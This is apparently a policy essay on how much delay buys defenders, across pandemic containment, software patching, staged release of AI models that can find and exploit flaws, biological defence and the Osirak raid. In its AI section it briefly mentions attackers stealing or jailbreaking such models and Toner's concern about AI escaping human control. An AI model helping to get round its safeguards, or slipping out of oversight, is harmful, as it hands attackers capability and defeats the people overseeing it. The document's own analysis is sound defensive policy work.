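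Boyd and colleagues found no consistent relationship between border restrictions and economic growth, and concluded that strict borders may not do much economic harm. But they compared five-year averages of income per person, which could miss a good deal of harm, since a 10% fall in a single year would lower the average by only about 2%. Even so, among the richest third of countries, those with the longest full bans saw this average fall by 0.9% between 2019 and 2020. It rose by 1.2% in rich countries with shorter bans and by 0.6% in those with none. This difference is a reason not to assume that bans do no economic harm, though it doesn't show that the bans caused it.

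Containment may also have caused deaths. Xin and colleagues cite their earlier estimate that Hong Kong had about 1,800 excess deaths from other diseases in 2020, possibly because people put off going to hospital or could not get care. That is more than eight times the city's deaths from locally caught COVID-19 during the two years of containment. New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, so containment does not always have this effect.

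The first phase of New Zealand's Royal Commission inquiry, published in November 2024, concluded that vaccination combined with elimination was fundamental to the country's COVID-19 response, according to 1News' *First phase of Royal Commission report into Covid-19 response released* (2024). According to The Spinoff's summary, the inquiry found that deaths and peak hospital admissions were lower than in almost every other rich country, but that strict rules left people in hospitals and aged care isolated and distressed.

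The second phase, published in March 2026, covered February 2021 to October 2022. The commissioners again credited the strategy with limiting deaths, but criticised how the government ended it. The Straits Times' *New Zealand Covid-19 curbs saved lives but brought social fiscal costs* quotes their finding that the government had not adapted early enough to later variants. By early 2022, public support had weakened so much that about 3,000 protesters occupied Parliament's grounds for 23 days, partly in opposition to vaccine mandates. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Covid response broadly effective but some flaws, inquiry finds*, the commissioners called the move away from elimination "far from smooth" and thought that Auckland's lockdown at the end of 2021 lasted longer than necessary. Auckland spent a total of more than six months in lockdown.

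The present government emphasises the financial cost of the response. In LiveNews.co.nz's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026), Health Minister Simeon Brown blames the previous Labour government for debt from a $60 billion recovery fund, more than half of which the commissioners found was not directly related to the pandemic. Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, described the response as robust and guided by the best evidence available at the time. The unrelated spending is a poor measure of the burden of delaying the virus, because a government can close a border without it. The months in lockdown and the separation from dying relatives are better measures, but weighing them against lives saved requires a judgement about how much they matter.

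In 2020 a closed border gave researchers time to develop a vaccine, though nobody then could be sure that one would work. In 2021 it gave countries time to vaccinate people, and every week was valuable while many old people were still waiting. Once everyone at high risk who wanted a vaccine had received one, another month helped much less, while keeping people apart continued to do harm. New Zealand's slow start to vaccination therefore prolonged its need for restrictions and left people exposed when delta arrived.

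The commissioners recommended that governments present any future elimination strategy as temporary, according to the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*. They also wanted officials to prepare earlier for an outbreak they could not contain. A date or vaccination target for ending containment would have given Hong Kong a reason to vaccinate people over 80 faster. Reopening on the chosen date would still have been a mistake if protection was not in place by then.

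## How long defenders take to repair software once a flaw is known

New Zealand and Hong Kong each had one race between vaccination and a virus. Software defenders race attackers many times a year, and there are often records of when a repair came out, when organisations installed it and when attackers first struck. These dates show how quickly defenders use the time they have.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

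A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker, who releases a corrected version, called a patch, for the people who run the software to install. The disclosure window is the time between that report and the publication of the technical details. It lets the maker write a patch while few people know about the flaw, and its fixed deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to patch a flaw it reports. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90, unless the maker has promised a patch within the next 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

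The team used to let software makers choose when details of a flaw would be published. Many patches took more than six months, and some never came. The flaws might not stay secret during the wait, because attackers often find the same flaws as researchers. Between February 2015 and July 2025, under a 90-day deadline, makers patched 1,629 of 1,927 flaws on time and another 238 during a 14-day extension. The other 60 were still unpatched when the details were published.

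Two extra weeks resolved four-fifths of the late cases. Two weeks at another point would probably have achieved less, because the team grants the extension only to makers who say they are nearly ready. Some makers might also have finished sooner if no extension had been available.

A patch protects users only once it is installed. Willis (2025), who writes for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has released a fix but the companies that build its component into their own products haven't yet passed it on. A phone's owner may have to wait for the chip maker and then for the phone maker. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details, so that companies further along the chain can prepare. Its 90-day deadline hasn't changed. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*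 lists flaws reported to Apple on October 30, 2026 with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

### What thirty more days are worth

Lead time is the time between learning of a danger and the date attackers can use it. The benefit of extending it depends on how many more systems are protected by that date. If F(t) is the share of systems patched t days after the patch's release, and attackers can strike on day T, delaying them by d days protects an additional F(T + d) − F(T) of systems. This gain is zero if nobody installs the patch during those days.

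Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers with the same flaw. It updates 960 of them quickly enough that the number of those still open to attack falls by three-quarters every 30 days, but nobody updates the other 40.

| Attackers can strike on | Computers still open | Still open 30 days later | Extra computers protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1,000 | 280 | 720 |
| Day 30 | 280 | 100 | 180 |
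| Day 60 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Day 90 | 55 | 44 | 11 |

A 30-day delay protects 720 computers if it begins when the patch is new, and 11 if it begins when the patch is three months old. No delay protects the 40 neglected computers unless somebody starts looking after them.

Real curves have a similar shape. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. Each record is one flaw on one machine. All the flaws are in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and repair time is measured from the date CISA listed the flaw. Qualys sells software for finding and repairing flaws, and it supplied the data for the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of security breaches. The table gives the 2025 results, with the last column calculated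 from the others.

| Time since listing | Open at the start | Open at the end | Repaired per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 28 days | 86% | 35% | 54 percentage points |
| Day 28 to day 91 | 35% | 21% | 7 points |
| Day 91 to day 182 | 21% | 13% | 2.4 points |
| Day 182 to day 364 | 13% | 9% | 0.7 points |

A thirty-day delay was worth about 75 times as much in the first month as in the second half of the year. The share of flaws that stay open for a long time depends on what Qualys counts. The same publication includes a separate analysis of critical flaws, in which 12% were still open after 90 days, rather than 21%.

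The early part of the curve is hard to speed up. In each of the four years, 58–63% of the flaws were still open a week after an organisation's scanners detected them. Qualys blames testing, limited hours for changing live systems and the order in which machines have to be updated, all of which take calendar time. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Verizon's analysts suggested this might be the fastest possible pace, a "speed of light", for repairs that wait for human approval. Qualys, which sells automation, concludes that only automation can help. Some organisations already do better by starting sooner, and in 2025 they repaired 63.7 million of these flaws before the agency listed them.

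Defenders may spend the extra days from a delay on other work when new flaws arrive faster than they can fix them. The number of records rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, and the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%.

### How soon attackers strike

Google's analysts estimate the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, where a negative number means that the attack came before the patch. Breaker Rolfe (2024) reports that it had fallen from 32 days to five in 2023. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts it at about −7 days for 2025.

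Defenders may usually have time to patch even if the average time from patch to exploitation is −7 days. If attackers exploited nine flaws 12 days after the patch and one flaw 180 days before it, the average would be about −7 days, but defenders would have had time to patch nine of the ten.

The real distribution is less favourable than that. Qualys examined 52 well-known flaws with complete records of when attacks began. Attackers used 26 of them before they were public, in one case 182 days before, and three more on the day of publication. Defenders had some warning for the other 23, but in about 17 of those cases the average organisation took longer to repair the flaw than attackers took to use it. Flaws with good records tend to be the ones that attracted the most attention, so the sample probably makes attackers look faster than they usually are.

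Most flaws never lead to a race between attackers and defenders. Of the 48,172 flaws that became public in 2025, Qualys counts 357 (0.74%) that attackers were using, that they could exploit remotely and that had working attack code. An organisation that took a year to repair one of the others may have lost nothing, but nobody can be sure in advance which flaws will be dangerous.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The average time to attack fell over those years even though the number of zero-days did not rise overall. Attackers may be starting earlier on flaws they find themselves, or exploiting patched flaws faster.

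Time still matters after the first attack, because the first attackers usually have few targets. Qualys tracks Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool, in an average organisation with about 400 vulnerable machines. Groups linked to China used the flaw against selected targets for a month before it became public in 2022. Russian military intelligence used it next, followed later by ordinary criminals and ransomware gangs.

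Qualys measures the danger in exposure-days, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days they stay vulnerable. The average organisation had about 12,000 exposure-days from the Follina flaw before it was published, 6,200 in the next 23 days and 14,600 over the rest of the year. If each exposure-day were equally dangerous, keeping the flaw from attackers until it became public would have removed 36% of the total danger, and repairing every machine by day 23 would have removed 44%.

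### The slow organisations behind the averages

Verizon's 2026 study covers breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of them began with an exploited flaw, and that for the first time this was more common than starting with a stolen password. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, data from more than 13,000 organisations show that they fully repaired 26% of the catalogued flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

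Qualys gives a median of nine days for 2025, unchanged from 2024. Qualys and Verizon seem to measure different things. Qualys times each machine separately, whereas Verizon measures the time to repair a flaw fully. An organisation that repairs 99 computers in the first week and the hundredth on day 43 has a short median by machine, but an attacker can still get in through the last computer until day 43.

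Qualys's median also excludes unfinished repairs. Among completed repairs, the mean time fell from 32.0 days in 2024 to 23.6 in 2025, while the share of flaws still open rose at every date Qualys checked. An organisation could lower its average repair time by leaving its most difficult machines unrepaired.

Even among completed repairs, a few very slow ones can make the mean much longer than the median. For a 2022 flaw known as Spring4Shell, the median was 49 days and the mean 266. The kind of machine explains part of the gap. Office computers typically got their patches within two weeks, but a flaw in the software that runs Cisco's network equipment took a median of 232 days, because repairing such equipment often interrupts a service that people depend on. A month's warning is therefore enough to patch most laptops but few routers. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on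 VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that, in Verizon's previous study, organisations had fully patched barely half of the zero-days in devices that connect their networks to the internet.

Other organisations are slow because they have decided not to spend much on security. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge" organisations and cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They think many of these firms have calculated that attackers won't bother attacking them, and note that firms tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make small targets worth attacking.

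If that is right, more warning alone does little for a firm that is slow to repair its software. Attackers first used one flaw in Oracle's WebLogic software 71 days after it became public, and the median repair took 125 days. Even if the attacks had started 30 days later, more than half of the repairs eventually made would still have been unfinished.

### WannaCry

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. On April 14 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a US National Security Agency tool for exploiting it. On May 12 attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days.

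Defenders had 59 days to install the patch, the last 28 of them after the tool became public. On Qualys's 2025 curve, between 21% and 35% of flaws would still be unrepaired after 59 days. The curve is only a rough guide to 2017, but it suggests that many computers could easily still be exposed after a two-month lead.

The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had been running either Windows without the patch or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. In March and again in April, the health service's technology agency had told hospitals to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had.

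Some of them could not easily have patched their computers before the attack. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP, which still ran inside some medical equipment, and released a patch to all XP users only after the attack had begun. But most infected computers worldwide ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released a patch in March.

Another 30 days would have helped organisations that were still patching their computers. A third warning might have achieved little at a hospital that had ignored two, where an inspection could have achieved more. On June 27, 46 days after WannaCry made the flaw famous, an attack called NotPetya exploited it again. NotPetya could also spread in a way that the patch did not block, so its damage isn't a measure of how many computers were still unpatched.

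WannaCry spread from one computer to another, so each patch also protected other machines, much as vaccination does. A few late repairs can therefore be valuable. Suppose an infected computer could pass the program to 20 others if all of them were open. The outbreak would then die out once fewer than 5% were open. In the example of 1,000 computers, the open share falls from 5.5% to 4.4% between day 90 and day 120, so the 11 repairs in that month would stop the outbreak. A program that can spread from each infected computer to thousands of others would keep spreading at a much lower open share, so a late month of repairs would make less difference.

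### Whether publishing a patch helps attackers

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Google Project Zero says that attackers quickly work out the full details from patches, even when the software's maker and the researcher try to withhold those details. It considers a public change to a program's source code usually equivalent to publishing the flaw. In the example of 1,000 computers, attackers who needed 30 days to learn from the patch would find 280 still vulnerable, while those who needed only a week would find about 735.

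In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records of attacks on decoy computers. Flaws with a patch attracted more attacks on average than flaws without one. After allowing for the time since publication, they found that releasing a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks, while releasing one for a secret flaw caused a burst of attacks that then faded.

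Keeping a flaw secret isn't safe either. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of files on 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before publication. After publication, attacks on some of these flaws increased up to 100,000-fold. The few early attackers chose their targets, while later ones attacked widely.

Project Zero argues that publishing the occasional unpatched flaw has no net short-term effect on what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe only one part of what an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably find another flaw. The team is judging its own policy, and its argument depends on the number of unpatched flaws staying small. By July 2025 it had published 95 unpatched flaws, out of more than 2,000 flaws in total.

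Whether a software maker should hold back a finished patch depends on who already knows about the flaw. If attackers are using it, waiting leaves every user exposed. If nobody else has found it, releasing the patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then try to exploit it before users install the fix. In that case, the maker can use the time before release to help other companies prepare their own patches.

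Google's Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of computer processor flaws that many companies had to repair together. The companies agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of the Linux operating system and began to guess the reason, and the details came out on January 3, before some repairs were ready.

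## AI models withheld while defenders prepare

Some AI models can now find software flaws that people had missed for decades. A company that builds such a model can give it to defenders before anyone else, much as Project Zero tells a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. The head start is useful only if defenders fix a good part of the flaws the model finds before attackers get a similar model.

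### Why access can only be delayed

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new biological weapon, and that some people would try. But she doubts that restrictions can work for longer than a couple of years, because matching any fixed level of ability costs less every year, even though training the world's best model costs more.

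*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training the language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that took $100 million to train would take $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. A government trying to control that capability would have to watch a few large companies at first and thousands of small ones later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

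She calls the gap between the first model with a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. One way to lengthen the buffer is to postpone wide availability, for example by keeping the newest models private for some months. Another is to predict the capability earlier. If trials show a year ahead that models will soon help novices make a pathogen, defenders gain a year without anyone withholding a model.

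Her argument applies only to a fixed level of capability. Restrictions on the most advanced systems could last longer, because training them may take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than a small number.

Toner doesn't claim the strategy will always work. If AI advances very fast, several new dangers could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking, and some defences may be too hard to build in time. She is also much less hopeful that adaptation can deal with AI that escapes human control. Societies are used to people misusing new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than people. A model that might escape control is also dangerous to its own developer from the start, so the danger may arrive as soon as the capability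 does.

### What defenders can do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an existing AI capability, given how far it has spread. They sort measures by when each takes effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more expensive to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

One example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff in order to steal secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. It can train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few of them open the most sensitive files, which is defence. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief who gets in learns less.

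For attacks on infrastructure, their remedies include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. Defenders can prepare these well before anyone knows what form an attack will take, because a spare pump keeps the water running whichever flaw the attacker used, whereas a patch has to wait until somebody finds the flaw. This avoids part of the difficulty that Ord called nearsightedness.

### How long the buffer lasts

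Withholding a model stops working once attackers can download an equally capable one. Anyone can copy and run the files of an open-weight model, so its developer can neither monitor how people use it nor take it back. In *Beyond Glasswing* (June 2026), the AI and security policy specialists Ee and Kraprayoon wrote that open-weight models had tended to lag the best private ones by about eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a shorter lag of about four months in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute put two leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

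Toner's figure of a couple of years measures the time until a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. Attackers with money can rent better hardware, so the shorter lags are more relevant to them.

Even four months could be an overestimate, because attackers need only steal a private model or trick it into helping. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time, refused 91.5% of test requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the model before it. OpenAI also runs separate filters and monitors accounts, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attackers who would succeed, but an attacker can try many times.

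A rival company can also catch up much sooner than open models do. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on May 7 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier. The buffer remained because OpenAI offered the version with fewer safeguards only to defenders it had vetted. But the length of a buffer depends on the least careful company able to build such a model, however restrained the first company is.

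### Who received Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

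Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools.

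In October Anthropic opened applications more widely. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers of access, all of which include a newer Mythos model. Security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers can apply for the first, which covers defensive work. The second also allows authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to test them. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government vet the group's members together.

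Organisations that joined later had less time to prepare. The table shows how much of the buffer each group would have left, depending on how long attackers took to obtain a model like Mythos Preview.

| Access from | Attackers catch up after 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| June 2 | 2 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| October 6 | None | 2 months | 6 months |

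Some of the October group probably had help earlier. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic began offering a successor model's cybersecurity abilities through security companies' products. Public models could also already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

### How many flaws defenders repaired

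Glasswing's partners searched mostly their own software. CNA reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scanning of open-source projects added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches released, based on data from 33 organisations. That would be about 7% of the number of flaws, but the ratio is rough because one patch can fix several flaws and many minor flaws may never get one.

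Some partners did far better. By May, Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws that it found in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model. In October, Kumari reported in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that, according to Anthropic, Google had patched all 62 flaws a later model had found in Chrome. Both organisations employ people to maintain their browsers and can send updates directly to users.

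Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws it reports to them. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 22 and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2.

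| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low share: most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers get before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more work than they could handle. The first reason no longer applies to those reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. By comparison, makers patched about 85% of flaws in time under Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

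That 60% overstates the danger, because Anthropic sent many reports without outside checks and maintainers may have judged some of them to be harmless. Nobody had sent maintainers reports at this rate before, either. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 640 flaws a month and learned of fewer than 100 patches a month. At that rate of patching, clearing the reports still open in November would take nearly four years, even if no new ones arrived. About 28,000 more candidates had not yet reached an outside reviewer or a maintainer.

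While this continues, an extra month of delay is worth little, since it allows about 100 more repairs. Each month would be worth more if there were more people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch on average, so the queue forms because there are too few maintainers for the number of reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In August the company set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers with repairs, and OpenAI has started a programme called Patch the Planet that works with maintainers.

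### Outside checks on the figures

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Its count rose by 15 between early September and November, while the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. The ledger probably lags behind, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic. But outsiders can't confirm the higher figure from the ledger.

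The company's claims about quality are also open to question. Outside security firms confirmed that 94% of the candidate flaws they reviewed were real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. These reports came from a newer Anthropic scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so the two rates are not directly comparable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's model and a maintainer had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

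In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a short response to the May figures, security expert Schneier complains that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about this, attackers could already have used public models to find much the same flaws, so withholding Mythos gained little time. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that Mythos does outperform other models, at least at carrying out attacks. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulations of a multistep attack.

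VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws (0.45%), and doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic had suggested. Qualys, using a somewhat stricter test, judged a similar share of all flaws published in 2025 dangerous (0.74%). But there would also be few attacks if the restrictions had worked, so the low share can't show whether they worked or were unnecessary. Evidence on that should come when models of similar ability are available to everyone, if many of the reported flaws are still unpatched.

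### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted particular uses of Astra instead of withholding the whole model. On September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra with safeguards that block such work. The advanced abilities would go first to a small group of testers, whom a company spokesperson described as people and organisations "responsible for protecting critical digital infrastructure" (Fortune, 2026).

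Wider defensive use was to follow through Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers that OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had introduced in August. Blue removes some of the filters that block legitimate security work, and Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. On a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, the specialised model in Red completed 95% and the general model in Blue completed 2%. A defender with access only to Blue therefore lacks many abilities that a determined attacker would want.

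OpenAI reported in August that the specialised model had found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker greater control of a machine. It said it was working with others to repair them, but published no count of repairs then or in its September announcement about Astra. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell how well defenders are using the delay. The staged release also annoyed ordinary users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon.

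### Organisations left out

Ee and Kraprayoon support early access for defenders, and in 2025 they proposed something similar to Glasswing. But they argue that access alone does little for hospitals, water utilities and port authorities, which have old systems, few security staff and no easy way to take equipment offline. Murphy and Stone called these organisations trailing-edge. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied market, and higher pay would not solve the shortage of specialists soon, because training can take years.

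They want governments to decide which services to protect first, pay for tools that work in a hospital or a waterworks, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is spending more than $40 million on software that finds and repairs flaws in hospital systems. They also worry that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large US firms. The June expansion partly addressed this by adding utilities and healthcare organisations, though 150 organisations is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic thinks will need help.

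Withholding a model has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon write that it delays useful applications, makes a company's claims about the model hard to check because few people can use it, and divides those with access from those without. The company deciding who gets access also has a commercial interest. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. This doesn't make its choices wrong, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to check who gets access and how many flaws they repair.

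### Why a few months achieve less in biology

Toner applies the same idea to biological weapons, where a delay of months helps defenders less than it does in software. She suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease detection, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not an expert and means these only as illustrations.

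Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws to learn what to repair, but a model that could help someone make a virus doesn't show which virus that person will choose. Work on a vaccine for a new virus can therefore begin only when the outbreak does, and the delay in releasing the model might have ended long before then. Vaccines also take longer to distribute than software patches, because a patch can be copied at almost no cost while every dose of a vaccine has to be made and injected.

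If a defence takes longer to prepare than the buffer lasts, defenders have to start before the dangerous capability exists. The table shows how much earlier they have to start. The three-year and eight-year projects are hypothetical, and the 250 days is CEPI's figure for the likely minimum time a vaccine would take.

| Defence | Time needed | Head start with a 4-month buffer | With an 8-month buffer |
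|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for one serious software flaw | 2 weeks | None | None |
| Vaccine against a known virus | 250 days | 4 months | 1 week |
| New factory or trained workforce | 3 years | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 4 months |
| Eight years of consecutive trials | 8 years | 7 years 8 months | 7 years 4 months |

Doubling the buffer to eight months almost removes the need for a head start on the vaccine, provided that defenders know which virus to prepare for. It makes little difference to the longer projects. If nobody has begun an eight-year series of trials when the capability appears, the trials will still have more than seven years left when the buffer ends.

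A few months can still be useful for finishing work that is already well advanced, like the Marburg vaccine candidate that Rwanda was able to use so quickly. A government could use them to buy masks from factories with spare capacity or, if the rules and software are ready, to extend DNA screening to suppliers that don't yet do it, but it could not invent a universal flu vaccine in that time.

Withholding a model for longer is also less attractive in biology if it slows the defenders. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder bioterrorists but would also hinder students and the scientists who fight diseases. Giving vetted researchers access, as Glasswing did for software, would avoid some of that loss but wouldn't shorten clinical trials.

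So in biology most preparation has to begin while the danger is still only a forecast. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun, because models were close to helping novices create known pathogens. A government that waited for proof would have lost that time, but acting on the forecast might have meant spending money too soon or on the wrong pathogen. That is a reason to begin with defences that work against many diseases, such as masks, spare vaccine factories and systems for detecting outbreaks. These are also useful against natural epidemics, so they would not be wasted if the danger from AI came later than expected.

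## Nuclear programmes set back by force and by agreement

Unlike a virus, a government can react to an attempt to delay it, and one that loses a reactor to an air strike may want a nuclear bomb more than it did before. Delaying a nuclear programme gives both sides time, so its value depends partly on which side uses the time better. Israel tried to delay Iraq's programme with a single air raid in 1981. A negotiated agreement delayed Iran's programme, and bombing later delayed it again.

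### The raid on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Fields writes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel claimed to have set back Iraq's nuclear ambitions by at least a decade, and that many Western officials came to see the raid as a success. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years.

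The claim depends on how soon the reactor could have supplied the material for a bomb. Some of the uranium inside a working reactor turns into plutonium, which a government can extract for weapons. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, collected estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The last column divides 5 kg, the amount he says the most sophisticated bomb design needs, by each estimate.

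| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Intelligence Agency | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Iraq may not have been able to build such an efficient bomb, so the real times would probably have been longer. The estimates also depend on nobody intervening. Reiter thinks somebody would have intervened, because French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. Producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and using extra fuel, which only France supplied. He concludes that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb.

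Critics of the inspections noted at the time that Iraq had already kept inspectors away for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. But Iraq had agreed to admit the technicians only until 1989, so his argument is stronger for the 1980s than for the years after.

### What Iraq did with the time

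In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme. She found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and harder route to a bomb. Without a reactor, its scientists turned to enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the rare form that can sustain an explosion.

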